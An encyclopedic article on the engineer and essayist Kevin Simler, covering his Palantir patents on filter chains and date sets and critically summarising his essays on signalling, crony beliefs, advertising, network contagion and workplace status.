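# Kevin Simler: engineer, essayist and co-author of The Elephant in the Brain

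## Education and engineering work

Kevin Simler is an American software engineer and essayist, best known for co-writing *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018) with the economist Robin Hanson. The book is about the motives people hide from one another and from themselves. Simler spent seven years at Palantir Technologies, which makes data-analysis software. He started a blog, Melting Asphalt, in 2012 and has also written for the blog Ribbonfarm.

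His essays and the book rely on a few terms, including *signalling*, which means acting so as to show others a quality they cannot observe directly, such as wealth, loyalty or skill. For example, someone who spends a Saturday carrying a friend's furniture up four flights of stairs signals loyalty, because anyone can see that they gave up the day.

Giving up a Saturday to carry a friend's sofa is also a *costly signal*, which others can believe because sending it would take too much from someone who lacked the quality it signals. A false friend can say "I'd do anything for you" as easily as a true one, but has much less reason to give up a day, because a false friend expects little from the friendship. However large the sacrifice, if it were equally worthwhile for both, it wouldn't show which kind of friend someone was.

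*Social status* is a person's standing in a group, which affects how others treat them. If someone often helps friends carry sofas, the friends may start to ask their opinion and forgive them for being late, because the helper has gained status. The helper may not have had any of this consciously in mind, and much of Simler's writing starts from that possibility.

### Berkeley, MIT and Palantir

According to *About*, a page of his blog that he last updated in June 2020, Simler graduated from Berkeley in 2004 with degrees in philosophy and computer science. He then started a PhD at MIT in computational linguistics, the study of human language using computer science. He left MIT in 2006 to join Palantir, where he worked for seven years as an engineer, engineering manager and product designer. He calls the job his "professional coming-of-age". He doesn't say when he left Palantir, but seven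 years from 2006 is about 2013, so he probably started the blog while he still worked there.

Palantir was young and very small when Simler joined in 2006. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2020), filed before it listed its shares, dates its founding to 2003. Shyam Sankar, now its chief technology officer, also joined in 2006 and was employee number 13, according to an author biography from the German bookseller Hugendubel. Simler's own number isn't public, but the host of a 2016 podcast interview, Invest Like the Best's *Exploring the Frontier*, introduces him as one of Palantir's earliest employees and engineers. Part of the interview covers how he helped create the company's culture, which he also wrote about in an essay for Ribbonfarm.

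The first customers were American intelligence agencies, which used the software in counterterrorism work. An undated Palantir brochure describes the product at an early stage and mentions version 2.1. It dates the company's founding to 2004, but the later legal filing is a safer source for that date. Palantir pitched the product as a way to divide work between people, who are best at seeing patterns, and computers, which are best at managing enormous amounts of data. An analyst would load databases, spreadsheets and plain documents into one system, which stored everything as objects, properties and relationships. For example, a person was an object, the person's name was a property, and a friendship between two people was a relationship.

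The analyst could then explore this material without learning a query language, the formal code normally used to search a database. A graph tool showed the links between objects, and a map tool handled questions about location. The underlying database recorded the source and security level of each piece of information, as well as who had added it and when. Colleagues could therefore share an investigation while keeping the most sensitive parts from anyone without clearance.

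Palantir says its commercial customers came later, but it was already designing financial software by March 2007, when it filed a patent application that listed Simler among the inventors. In the 2016 interview, the host of Invest Like the Best described clients ranging from the Department of Defense to the world's largest hedge funds.

### Filter chains

Simler's patents are the most detailed public evidence of what he built. One of them is US patent 8,041,714, "Filter chains with associated views for exploring large data sets", which Palantir filed for in September 2008 and the patent office granted on 18 October 2011. Patent Leaderboard's *Kevin Simler* lists Andrew Aymeloglu, Brandon Burr and Garry Tan as his co-inventors. A year later, the same four obtained a continuation, a follow-on patent that makes new claims for an invention already described. The explanation below follows the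 text of that continuation, *Filter chains with associated views for exploring large data sets* (Aymeloglu, Simler and colleagues, 2012).

The inventors' intended user was a financial analyst facing thousands of stocks, bonds and other tradable instruments. Some facts about an instrument, such as its sector, hardly change, while others, such as its price and trading volume, accumulate daily. The inventors wrote that analysts in this position fell back on "inexact hunches, experience, and cumbersome spreadsheets".

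A filter chain starts with a set of items, such as the 500 stocks in the S&P 500 index, and applies a series of links to it. Each link has a membership criterion, which is a function that selects certain items, and a set operation, which combines those items with the set produced by the previous links. Intersection keeps only the items in both sets, union keeps the items in either, and subtraction removes the selected items.

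The inventors' main example is a search for technology stocks that gained value during 2008:

1. The system gathers the 500 stocks.
2. The first criterion, "tech sector", picks out the technology stocks among them. The operation is intersection, so only those stocks go forward.
3. The second criterion computes each remaining stock's return for 2008 and picks out those above zero. The operation is intersection again, and what remains is the answer.

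In symbols, if $S_{i-1}$ is the set that arrives at link $i$, $M_i$ is the set that the link's criterion picks out, and $\circ_i$ is the link's set operation, then the set that leaves is

$$S_i = S_{i-1} \circ_i M_i.$$

The set operation is needed even though $S_i$ and $M_i$ are the same at each step in the example above. A second example in the patent also starts from the S&P 500 and uses "tech sector" as the criterion, but changes the operation to subtraction. The criterion still selects the technology stocks, but the result is now every stock in the index except those, so the same criterion can be used to keep stocks or exclude them.

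A union link is useful only when its criterion can search a pool wider than the current set, such as every instrument in the system. If the criterion looks only at stocks already in the set, adding its picks changes nothing. The worked examples apply each criterion to the current set, but the text doesn't rule out other sets. It also allows a chain to start from the empty set, which would be pointless unless some link could bring in items from outside.

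The order of the links can matter too. Suppose one link keeps the technology stocks and another keeps the best-performing tenth of whatever reaches it. If the sector link comes first, the analyst gets the best-performing tenth of the technology stocks. If the ranking link comes first, the analyst gets only the technology stocks in the top fifty of the whole index, which could be none in a bad year for the sector.

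These searches use ordinary set algebra, and a competent database programmer could have written them as queries. The more interesting part of the design is the "filter view", which gives each link its own picture of the data after all the earlier links have been applied. The picture might be a histogram, a scatterplot, a timeline or a treemap (a chart that divides a rectangle into areas of different sizes). One option, the "smudges" view, draws bars whose colour grows more saturated as the quantity rises.

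Analysts can also use the pictures as controls. The histogram view divides the values of a measure into non-overlapping ranges, called buckets, and the height of each column shows the number of instruments in that bucket, on a linear or logarithmic scale. When the analyst drags the pointer across part of the horizontal axis, the selected range becomes the link's new membership criterion. The analyst's machine sends the selection to a server, which rebuilds the chain, runs it and returns the remaining items for a new picture. In one illustration, the group on screen holds 3,227 instruments, too many to read through as a list, but a person can see at a glance where they cluster and select that part.

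The original patent protects this loop. Its first claim, as given in RPX's online record of the patent, *Filter chains with associated views for exploring large data sets*, requires at least two links, a view for each, and a final step in which the user's interaction with a view changes the criterion behind it. The continuation is broader, since its first claim covers retrieving a stored chain of two or more links and does not require a view.

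As in the brochure, the machine does the counting and the person looks for the pattern, though here the data concern stocks rather than suspects. Aymeloglu and colleagues suggest that the method could also filter job seekers in a personnel system or members of a community under sociological study. The patent is limited as evidence about Simler's own work. It lists four inventors without dividing the credit among them, and the design it describes may differ from the product that customers used.

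### Date sets

The March 2007 application became US patent 8,036,971, "Generating dynamic date sets that represent market conditions". Date sets select periods of time, rather than instruments as filter chains do. Nick Miyake joined Aymeloglu, Tan and Simler on this patent, which the patent office granted a week before the filter-chain patent.

An analyst who suspects that a stock behaves differently in volatile markets first has to find the volatile periods. *Generating dynamic date sets that represent market conditions* (Aymeloglu, Tan and colleagues, 2012) describes a method for finding such periods. It starts with an instrument and a measure of it, such as closing price or volatility. The software runs one or more "date set computers" over the history of that measure. One type finds periods when the measure was trending up or down, another finds periods when it was above or below a threshold,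 and a third finds peaks and troughs. The analyst sets the parameters, such as how high a bump must be to count as a peak, and the software marks the matching periods on the chart.

Analysts can combine these conditions and save them as a "market theme". The software can then look for other instruments that moved with the first one during the periods that fit the theme, or send an alert when current conditions start to match it. The inventors wanted people without technical training to be able to back-test trading ideas, which means checking them against past data before risking money, and to share their trading models with colleagues.

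### Later patents and the missing years

Simler's name is on at least ten Palantir patents. Eight of them also name Aymeloglu and Tan, which suggests that he spent much of his time there in one small group working on tools of this kind. According to Patent Leaderboard, four of the eight date from 2016, and they cover subjects such as generating time series and modelling objects in large data sets. *Filter chains with associated multipath views for exploring large data sets* (Kumar, Canfield and colleagues, 2014), which he worked on with a different team, extends the filter chain into a "multipath explorer" that lays out a whole population of data as a tree.

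The patents' grant dates are a poor guide to when Simler did the work. The date-set patent took four and a half years to get from filing to grant, and the 2016 patents came out about three years after he seems to have left. *Filter chains for exploring large data sets* (Kumar, Canfield and colleagues, 2022) is the most recent and the most likely to mislead. Palantir filed the application in September 2019, and the patent office granted it in May 2022. It has the same five inventors as the 2014 patent and describes the same multipath explorer, so it is almost certainly further protection for old work rather than a sign that Simler had gone back to Palantir.

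The publisher's biography for *The Elephant in the Brain* says Simler spent ten years as a programmer, product designer and engineering director, and that he advises startups on technology, leadership and recruiting. His own page accounts for seven years, names one employer and gives his management title as engineering manager. The two accounts can both be true. He was at MIT for at least part of the time between Berkeley and Palantir, so the extra three years probably fall between about 2013 and the book's publication in 2018, though jobs before or during his studies could make up some of them.

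No reliable public source names any employer of Simler's besides Palantir, or any of the startups. The podcast Going Deep with Aaron interviewed him about the book, and the biography it published with the interview mentions his years at Palantir but no other job. There is also no reliable account of any engineering work since June 2020, when he last updated his page.

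## Melting Asphalt: the blog and its main essays

On the *About* page of Melting Asphalt, Simler says he started the blog in 2012 as an "exhaust pipe for my intellectual life" and an excuse to practise writing. He borrowed the image from the essayist and investor Paul Graham, who wrote that people who aren't allowed to act on new ideas stop having them. Graham was writing about startups, but Simler found that publishing his ideas on a blog also helped him have more.

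By June 2020 Simler had published more than 300,000 words on Melting Asphalt by his own count, enough for three or four books. He still found it hard to finish posts, and he cringed at his early writing, which he took as a sign of progress.

The blog's name comes from a passage by the novelist Isabel Allende, in which a man knocks on doors along a hot coast and stops now and then to help iguanas whose feet have stuck in the melting asphalt. Simler says he doesn't know what the name means.

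Simler grouped some of his early essays into series, which he last listed in December 2014. The first is a four-part tour of *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind* (1976) by the psychologist Julian Jaynes. Jaynes argued that people in the ancient world weren't conscious in the modern sense and obeyed hallucinated voices they took for gods. Three other essays cover personality, and three cover "post-atheism", including "Religion Refactored" and "The Spirituality of Science". The list also includes his essays for Ribbonfarm.

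### Several agents in one brain

*Neurons Gone Wild* (December 2013), the third part of Melting Asphalt's Jaynes series, is about whether one brain can contain several agents with their own aims. Simler defines an agent as anything capable of autonomous, intelligent, goal-directed behaviour. He treats agency as a matter of degree, so a child has less of it than a parent, and a plant growing towards the sun has a little.

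He begins with single neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested in an interview that neurons are selfish, an idea he credited to the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung. Human cells descend from cells that lived on their own for about a billion years. Most of them lost their independence when they became parts of bodies, but Dennett speculated that neurons had recovered some of it, as pigs do when they go feral. A neuron with no useful work loses its supply of certain chemicals and eventually dies, so neurons have to compete for work.

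Dennett's evidence was how readily brains reorganise themselves. When the neuroscientist Mike Merzenich sewed a monkey's fingers together, the areas of cortex representing the separate fingers shrank, then recovered after the stitches came out. When people wear a blindfold for eight weeks, their visual cortex starts to adapt to reading Braille.

Simler then builds upwards from neurons in three more levels:

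- Modules are groups of neurons with one narrow job, such as detecting edges in what the eye sees.
- "Sub-personal agents" are drives such as hunger, curiosity and addiction, which people can feel pulling at them.
- The self is at the top, as the dominant agent and the one that deals with other people.

Simler argues that because neurons already compete, the brain doesn't have to create agency from nothing, and new agents grow in it easily. The self may be one of these agents rather than something genes specify in advance. If so, a brain might sometimes grow a second self, much as an embryo occasionally grows a second head. His possible examples include hallucinated voices, possession trances and "tulpas", imaginary companions that some people deliberately cultivate through about a hundred hours of attention.

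Addiction is his clearest example. When someone smokes for the first time, a small agent forms around the pleasure. Each cigarette strengthens it, until it can use the smoker's planning and reasoning to get more nicotine. The smoker sincerely wants to stop but keeps buying cigarettes, and Simler thinks the simplest explanation may be that a second agent wants the nicotine.

The argument is weakest at its lowest level, that of individual neurons. The philosophy blog Conscious Entities answered Dennett's idea of feral neurons with "a resounding no", and questioned how competing neurons could produce well-formed sentences, let alone a coherent personality. A commenter in the online thread *dennett on the selfish neuron etc* added that natural selection has little chance to act on neurons within one lifetime. Dennett himself had been more cautious a few years earlier. In his 2008 answer to Edge's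 *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?*, he wrote that neurons, unlike cancer cells, are still good team players.

Simler says at the start that he doesn't know how much of the essay is true. His partial defence is that agency is a way of describing a system, justified when it helps to explain what the system does. The inner addict could then be a good description even if no neuron is selfish. But this defence undercuts his claim that larger agents inherit their agency from neurons, since a cell can't pass on a way of being described. On this reading, the remaining question is the more modest one of whether it helps a patient to treat an addiction or a voice as if it were someone. Simler thinks it sometimes does, and suggests that exorcism might occasionally work for that reason, but he offers no trial of it.

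### Advertising and other people's opinions

In *Ads Don't Work That Way* (September 2014), Simler argues against a popular theory of advertising that he calls "emotional inception". According to the theory, people who see enough pictures of happy Coke drinkers come to associate Coke with happiness, and later buy it without quite knowing why. He thinks this makes people seem easier to manipulate than they are. Pavlov's dogs learned to associate a bell with food, but they were actually fed, whereas someone who looks at a billboard gets nothing.

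Simler agrees that many ads work, and says most of them work by giving people useful information. People learn that a drain cleaner exists, or that Disney has staked its reputation on family-friendly films. An enormous billboard in Times Square is a costly signal of commitment to a product, because a company that planned to drop the product next year would have little reason to pay for the billboard. None of this explains an ad that shows a bottle of Corona on a beach, since a Heineken would look just as good there.

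Simler calls his explanation "cultural imprinting". After enough beach ads, everyone knows that Corona stands for relaxation. A guest who wants to seem relaxed can then bring Corona to a barbecue and expect the other guests to get the message, even if the ads haven't changed how the guest feels about the beer. This depends on common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the image, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on.

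The two theories lead to different predictions. Suppose an advertiser can reach 100 million people during the Super Bowl, or a million on each of 100 smaller programmes. The two options should be worth about the same if ads work by private association, but the Super Bowl should be worth more if they work by cultural imprinting, because each viewer knows that millions of others are watching. Simler suspects it is worth more, but admits he doesn't know.

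He also expects few image ads for things people use in private, and asks whether readers can name a single brand of bed sheet. Cultural imprinting would explain why Corona doesn't advertise itself as a party beer to students and a thoughtful one to public-radio listeners. If it did, a guest at a barbecue couldn't tell which version the others had seen.

These examples are suggestive, but they aren't much of a test. Readers pointed out that Wamsutta does advertise its sheets, and that American tourists first drank Corona in Mexican beach towns, so the beer's association with the beach isn't arbitrary. Simler added both points in footnotes but maintained that sheet ads are rare because hardly anyone sees other people's sheets. They may also be rare because people don't buy sheets very often, so advertisers have less to gain.

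A reader in the forum discussion *ads dont work that way* objected, more basically, that the distinction is "splitting hairs", because ads create associations either way and people also absorb the fact that everyone else has absorbed them. Simler partly accepts this in the essay, where he calls imprinting a much shallower form of inception. But the difference has practical consequences. Someone who finds the beach ads ridiculous might still take Corona to a party, which is why Simler thinks learning to look at ads critically gives so little protection. If Simler is right, someone who drinks alone at home should have no reason to pay extra for the image, but they would still pay extra if the ads had changed how they felt about the beer. An experiment could test this, but Simler doesn't cite one. He and Hanson returned to advertising in their book's chapter on consumption.

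### Beliefs as employees

In *Crony Beliefs* (November 2016), Simler argues that people also choose beliefs with their friends in mind. He wanted to know why other people's beliefs so often look absurd while one's own seem sensible. He didn't want to call the believers stupid, because their brains work much like everyone else's.

Simler compares beliefs to employees. Acme, an imaginary property developer, works in a town where companies get building permits only if they hire the city council's friends and relatives. Acme hires the mayor's nephew, Robert, who is hopeless at the job. Robert attends meetings and makes spreadsheets like anyone else, but his boss covers for his mistakes and never fires him, because employing him keeps the mayor friendly.

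Simler argues that brains "hire" beliefs in the same two ways. A *merit belief* is useful because it is accurate and helps its holder act. A person holds a *crony belief* for its social rewards, not its accuracy. Many beliefs bring both kinds of reward, so he places beliefs on two axes, practical value and social value, and keeps the two labels for those where one value far exceeds the other. A crony belief can also be true, just as the mayor's nephew can be good at his job.

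Because crony beliefs wouldn't survive ordinary checking, their holders have to protect them. Simler suggests looking for beliefs that people love to announce, hold with too much confidence and won't bet on. The best sign is strong emotion. If a neighbour tells him that his daughter's football match starts at five, not six, he is grateful, but few people feel grateful when someone corrects their politics.

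He then accuses the reader of holding a crony belief about climate change, whichever side they're on. He argues that almost nobody can act on such a belief in a way that benefits them personally only if it's true. He allows exceptions, such as a hedge fund that bets on the future climate. For everyone else, he says, the rewards come from other people's approval.

This goes too far, because people pick up many beliefs by trusting sources that have served them well elsewhere. Someone who relies on scientists about medicines and weather forecasts will probably believe them about the climate too, even if no friend ever asks. Simler would still call the belief a crony, since he classifies beliefs by their rewards and says that no appeal to evidence can rebut the charge. But then the label covers both a person who read the research carefully and a person who copied their friends, so it gives little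 idea of which one to trust. He also warns earlier in the essay that outsiders can never be certain why someone adopted a belief, which is hard to reconcile with accusing every reader at once.

Some philosophers doubt that crony beliefs can exist. *What are Crony Beliefs?*, on the website of the American radio programme Philosophy Talk, defines them as beliefs people hold partly because they want to hold them. If belief aims only at truth, as the philosophers it cites hold, then nobody can believe something just because it would be convenient. An offer of money, for example, would not make someone believe for an hour that Paris is in Spain.

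Simler can answer that his account doesn't depend on a deliberate choice. The brain responds to social rewards without the person noticing, and the person experiences the result as an ordinary conviction. That leaves open why people don't simply lie, which would bring the same approval and leave their private beliefs accurate. He takes up this question in an appendix, and the theory of strategic self-deception in his book is an answer to it.

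Some people who profess very strange beliefs are probably lying. In *Believing in Shmeliefs*, the philosopher Neil Levy considers the proposal that such people have mistaken their imaginings for beliefs. He argues that some of them are insincere, and that the content of the professed beliefs explains much of the remaining evidence. So at least some of the claims about aliens and conspiracies that Simler set out to explain may not express beliefs of any kind.

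If a well-meaning executive tightens performance reviews, Acme either fires Robert and loses its permits or works harder to hide him. Teaching one person critical thinking has the same drawback, because their friends will still reward the old beliefs. Simler would therefore rather change what whole groups reward, and his model is Less Wrong, an online community whose members try to judge one another on accuracy. He is less sure of his broadest claim, that social incentives cause all of people's biggest thinking errors, and says he made it partly to attract counterexamples.

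### How things spread through networks

In *Going Critical* (May 2019), his first interactive essay, Simler looked at how habits spread through a group. He used one simple model to cover diseases, wildfires, fashions and nuclear reactions, and included simulations that readers can run and adjust.

The model is a grid of points, each connected to four neighbours. A point is either susceptible or infected, and "infected" can mean that a person has measles or has taken up meditation. At each step, an infected point infects each susceptible neighbour with a fixed probability, called the transmission rate. In one version, infected points then drop out for good, as people do when they die or become immune. In the version Simler mostly uses, they become susceptible again, as someone who gives up meditation might later go back to it.

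In that second version, one infected point has five chances to keep the infection going at each step: its four neighbours, plus a chance to stay infected itself. If the transmission rate is $p$, one infected point leads on average to $5p$ infected points at the next step. Some of those may try to infect the same neighbour, so after $n$ steps the average number infected is at most

$$(5p)^n.$$

At a transmission rate of 10%, $5p$ is 0.5, so the average at least halves with every step. After ten steps it is below 0.001, so the chance that the infection is still present is less than one in a thousand. At 50%, $5p$ is 2.5 and the infection can grow, but it can still die out by luck. Simler calculates that all five chances fail on the first step about 3% of the time, because $0.5^5$ is roughly 0.03.

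By this calculation, the infection is certain to die out below 20%. Simler's own tests put the threshold between 22% and 23%. It is higher because infected points next to each other waste some of their chances to spread the infection on the same neighbours. Starting more infections doesn't change the threshold, and below it they only produce more small outbreaks that die out. Making some points immune raises the threshold, which is how vaccination can protect unvaccinated people.

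Extra connections lower the threshold, and Simler uses this to explain why cities have more culture than the countryside. Suppose a new fashion has a transmission rate of 15%. In a village where everyone has four neighbours, $5p$ is 0.75 and the fashion will disappear. In a city centre where everyone has eight, there are nine chances and the average is 1.35, so it could catch on. The villagers are just as open to the fashion, but they don't meet enough people to keep it going.

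That explanation assumes ideas spread like measles, with each contact carrying a separate chance of transmission. People often take up a new habit only after several friends have done so, which researchers call complex contagion. Decoherency (2019) praised Simler's simulations but noted that Nicky Case, another maker of interactive essays, had also covered complex contagion. If people adopt a fashion only after three friends wear it, its spread depends partly on whether those friends know the same people, so counting contacts alone can mislead.

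Large differences between people complicate the modeling of diseases. *Epidemic amplification by correlated superspreading* (2025) shows mathematically that an epidemic can persist even when the average infected person infects fewer than one other, if people who infect many others tend to infect people who do the same. The paper's analysis of 4,747 transmission trees (records of who infected whom) suggests that such bursts of infection are common. Simler's city simulation has a mild form of the effect because its best-connected points are next to one another. He says he chose a grid because it was easy to draw.

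He ends with scientific research, comparing careerists to immune points that block the spread of real knowledge. He had been dismissive of academia since his short time as a PhD student, but writes that working through the model changed his mind about its importance.

### Outbreak and after

Ten months later, Simler (2020) adapted the grid to a pandemic in *Outbreak*. He kept the transmission rate but made recovered people permanently immune, and added an incubation period when people spread the disease without symptoms. Readers could also change how far people travelled, how many others they met each day, how many patients died and how many the hospitals could treat. The threshold in his first version was about 35%, well above the one in *Going Critical*, so neither number is an estimate for a real disease.

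In the final exercise, 3% of patients die if they get proper care, and the hospitals can treat 5% of the population at once. When infections exceed that limit, the death rate doubles. If the reader does nothing, about 6% of patients die, which means nearly everyone falls ill while the hospitals are full. The reader then tries to lower the death rate by slowing the spread. Simler found that cutting daily encounters had a dramatic effect and travel limits helped most when they came early.

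He warned that he wasn't an epidemiologist and that this was "not an attempt to model COVID-19", but he ended by urging readers to cancel everything and stay at home. The simulation shows why fewer meetings slow an infection, but it can't show how strict a real lockdown should be or what harm it would do, and he relied on other people's work for that. By December 2021 he thought that COVID-19 would not go away and that vaccines and masks were increasingly a matter of personal choice, according to the posts collected by upcarta, a site that gathers people's public recommendations.

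Simler couldn't get his simulations to run in the blog's ordinary software, so he put them on separate pages and posted a short notice on the blog, *Outbreak* (2020), with a link. In August 2026 it was still the newest essay on the home page, and he doesn't seem to have published a later one anywhere else. His known public remarks since then are mostly short posts on Twitter. In January 2022 he recommended Sarah Constantin's "Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences" as a "great post about GPT", OpenAI's language model. The latest remark that upcarta lists is a book recommendation from March 2024.

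## Essays for Ribbonfarm

Ribbonfarm was the blog of the writer and consultant Venkatesh Rao, and its archive runs from 2007 to 2024. Rao wrote most of it, but about sixty people contributed. Simler wrote nine essays totaling 33,392 words, according to Ribbonfarm's *Statistics*. Only Rao and Sarah Perry wrote more.

Rao's theme was "refactoring", a programmers' term for reorganising code without changing what it does. In *Refactorings Extended* (Ribbonfarm, January 2013), he announced that Simler, Mike Travers and Drew Austin would each write four to six posts that year as paid "blogging residents". All three had written guest posts for him in 2012. Rao asked them what refactoring meant, and Simler answered "finding new structures for existing ideas", which he distinguished from original research and from popularisation. His essays for the blog fit that description, as he usually takes something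 that anthropologists, economists or biologists already know and applies it to a place like an office.

The theme of Simler's residency was the "Biology of Human Behavior". Ribbonfarm's *completed residencies* describes it as a study of how society is anchored to biology, through such things as body language, eye contact and touch. Simler lists seven essays, most of which have exact dates in Ribbonfarm's *Full Archive (1,117 posts)*:

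1. "Anthropology of Mid-Sized Startups" (29 October 2012)
2. "Honesty and the Human Body" (5 March 2013)
3. "The Economics of Social Status" (1 May 2013)
4. "Consciousness: An Outside View" (1 July 2013)
5. "Projected Presence" (4 September 2013)
6. "UX and the Civilizing Process" (7 November 2013)
7. "Technical Debt of the West" (2014)

The first essay came out before the residency began, so it must be one of the guest posts, which Simler later counted with the rest. The last essay isn't among the posts for 2013, but Simler had listed it by the end of 2014.

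He wrote two more essays after the residency, "Minimum Viable Superorganism" in February 2016 and "The Leaning Tower of Morality" in November 2017. In January 2018, Ribbonfarm recommended his book in a post also titled "The Elephant in the Brain" and called him a "long-time contributor and editor-at-large", without explaining what the editing involved.

### The startup as a tribe

In *Anthropology of Mid-Sized Startups* (2012), Simler claims that a company of 10 to 1,000 people works much like a tribe. The middle of that range is Dunbar's number, roughly 150, an estimate of how many stable relationships one person can maintain. A company below the range is just a working group, and one above it needs formal rules to hold it together. Simler thought engineers, himself included, were likely to miss the resemblance to a tribe because they spend so much time on formal systems.

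Simler takes his methods from people who study whole societies. One of them, Geert Hofstede, surveyed IBM's staff around the world and compared their cultures on a few scales, such as how far people accept unequal power. Simler says that on these scales, startups welcome uncertainty, let people criticise the boss and depend on close teamwork. He says these traits fade as a startup grows, because it has more to lose, it hands out titles, and people who do little work become harder to spot.

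Simler describes a single company with a method borrowed from the historian David Hackett Fischer, who divided each of four American regional cultures into a couple of dozen "ways", such as speech ways and dress ways. A startup has meeting ways, email ways and firing ways. He advises new employees to investigate them, preferably before they accept the job, because companies rarely write them down. If a company says it rewards merit, for example, a candidate can check whether its promotions, pay and meetings fit the claim.

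Simler drew the examples from his own work. He says he had been doing "amateur ethnography" among startups for seven years, which roughly matches his time at Palantir, though he doesn't name the company. He had seen employees paint murals, play team sports and ironically wear suits to work. One company had neon workout shirts.

He argues that these rituals both cheer people up and change who knows whom. Suppose an engineer who thinks the IT department does nothing sits beside someone from IT at a company dinner. The next time something breaks, the engineer has a person to ask and may find it harder to dismiss the whole department. Simler suggests that such new connections can affect the product, since the way teams communicate shapes what they build.

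He also compares startups to religions. The sociologist Émile Durkheim held that a group treats things as sacred when they represent its shared interests. Simler's example is the company logo, which brand guidelines separate from everything else on the page by a set distance. A company can also treat the quality of its code as sacred, though he warns that people then tend to forget the tradeoffs. He objects to orthodoxy, because a startup that punishes people for wrong beliefs can't learn about its market.

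The religious comparison exposes a gap in the argument. Simler quotes a paper on religion for the claim that rituals which require sacrifice build trust because they show commitment. But most of the rituals on his own list require little of employees. Someone who plans to resign next month can still eat the free dinner and keep the hoodie. The dinner may make colleagues friendlier, but it does little to show which of them are loyal.

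A reader called Kay objected that people know they can leave a company whenever they like, so they never belong to it as they belong to a family. Kay suspected that the tribe was an illusion that suited upper management. Another reader, Robin, replied that all cultures grow out of mundane activities and that culture can expose conflicts as well as smooth them over, but agreed that a startup isn't a real tribe, since hardly anyone joins for life. Simler didn't answer either of them. Kay's objection doesn't undermine Simler's advice to newcomers, because even people who expect to leave have to learn the local customs. It is a stronger objection to his account of solidarity, because solidarity within a company may depend mostly on pay and prospects.

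### Status as money

Simler's second subject was how people win and use standing within such a group. In *The Economics of Social Status*, he follows the anthropologist Joseph Henrich in separating two kinds of status. *Prestige* is status that others freely grant to someone they admire and want to be near, while *dominance* rests on the power to intimidate. Simler's examples are Meryl Streep for prestige and Joseph Stalin for dominance. The same person can have both, like a surgeon whom trainees admire but are afraid to question.

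Simler claims that people earn status, spend it and exchange it for other things, much as they do with money. He defines status as the total influence a person has over the other members of a community, so someone can have little at work and a lot at church. He says he drew on *the red paperclip theory of status*, an earlier Less Wrong post that described people trading status for money, sex, knowledge and favours.

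Simler lists the moves that managers and their staff make when they negotiate over a task. Suppose a manager needs a report from an analyst by Friday. If she demanded it, she would be treating him as low status, and if she asked for it as a favour, she would be treating him as high status. Instead, she asks whether he "could" do it, which implies that he is free to refuse, and says he'd be really good at it. If he agreed at once, he would accept a lower status, and if he refused outright, he would claim a higher one. He says he is rather busy, so she postpones one of his other deadlines, and he agrees.

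On Friday she thanks the analyst in front of the team. Simler thinks public occasions matter most, because a person's status depends partly on what people believe everyone else thinks, and in public they can watch one another react. If she had said nothing, the analyst would probably have felt insulted, which Simler takes as a sign that status was part of what he expected in return. A few months later, when his colleagues still remember the report, the analyst uses the status it gave him to ask for a more interesting project.

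Simler tests status against the three functions economists assign to money. Status works as a medium of exchange. It also stores value, though less reliably than gold. It is worst as a unit of account, because nobody can measure it precisely or add it up across people.

The comparison is most useful for explaining how an office goes wrong. According to Gresham's law, bad money drives out good, because people spend their doubtful coins first and keep the sound ones. Simler sees the same thing in offices. Once people can win status by talking themselves up, everyone concentrates on getting credit and avoiding blame, and "only a sucker does any real work". Boing Boing's *Is a reputation economy really an economy?* (2015) highlighted this passage.

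Simler calls a culture efficient if its trades in status tend to serve the group's goals, and he defines office politics as any attempt to win status in ways that don't. Dominance complicates this account because he thinks an organisation needs some of it to keep people in line, but it also silences the criticism that leaders need.

The main weakness is that status doesn't change hands as money does. If the manager pays the analyst $50, she has $50 less, but if she thanks him, she may lose nothing and may even gain a reputation for generosity. Simler says status is roughly zero-sum, meaning one person's gain is another's loss, but he concedes in a note that a more trusting community can give its members more status overall. That is a large concession, since a good office might create status continually.

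A reader in the Less Wrong discussion *link the economics of social status* found a similar problem with apologies. Simler describes an apology as a ritual lowering of one's own status. But he defines status as influence, and a good apology can increase a person's influence. The reader also doubted Simler's idea that members of a community agree on how to measure status. Social dancers all admire good dancing, the reader wrote, but they don't agree on everything else.

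As part of his biological evidence, Simler cited an experiment by Amy Cuddy and colleagues in which people had more testosterone and less of the stress hormone cortisol after holding high-status poses. In October 2017 he added a note calling the research discredited, though he still believed that hormones play some part in status. His account of office trades doesn't depend on the experiment.

### Why self-interested people serve a group

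Simler's status essay describes how an office can waste people's desire for status. In *Minimum Viable Superorganism* (2016), he asks how the same desire could hold a group together. He uses "superorganism" to mean any group that acts together towards shared goals, from a party-planning committee to the 5,000 or so developers of the Linux kernel. He wanted to find the simplest arrangement that could produce one from people who care only about themselves.

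Simler imagines 100 neighbours in the countryside who would all benefit from a fence to keep out wild animals. Each would rather let the others build it, so nobody does. Economists call this the free-rider problem. A government could make everyone work, but the people in it would first have to cooperate with each other, which is the same problem. One very strong man could also force the neighbours to work, but Simler thinks such a man would gain more by robbing them than by leading them.

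Simler's solution is a rule: "Individuals should grant social status to others for advancing the superorganism's goals." He illustrates it with the fable of the mice who want to hang a bell on the cat but can't find a volunteer. If they kept offering more status, some ambitious young mouse would eventually decide the glory was worth the risk.

This seems only to move the problem, because someone has to buy the hero's drinks and each mouse could leave that to the others. Simler answers that people who celebrate a hero are also serving their own interests. The hero has just proved to be a useful ally, and a drink is a cheap way to start a friendship. The hero works to win admiration, and the admirers give it in the hope of winning the hero's favour, so neither has to care about the group.

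Simler uses the example of a cooperative restaurant to show how much a group might depend on prestige. Ten people own a pizza restaurant and split the profits equally. If one of them stays late and earns the restaurant an extra $200, that owner gets only $20, which may not be worth the evening. Simler argues that such restaurants survive because the other owners notice who stays late and think less of those who never do. If their opinion of someone falls far enough, they can make life unpleasant until that person sells their share.

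Simler uses the same mechanism to explain how groups like "the Global Elite" could act together without a conspiracy. A politician passes a law that helps the banks, and at the next conference a bank's chief executive is a little friendlier than before. Nobody has to plan anything or admit to being on a side. But the people involved must meet, and the result can only be a slow drift in one direction, so he thinks nobody could fake a moon landing this way.

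Several readers thought he had left out other reasons for helping. John Michael Thomas pointed to people who work for good causes anonymously. Simler admitted that he had ignored altruism completely and called this "an analytical bias", but he replied that somebody usually notices such work, "even if it's just your spouse". That is a weak answer, because a spouse's good opinion is a small reward for years of work and does little for a person's standing in the group.

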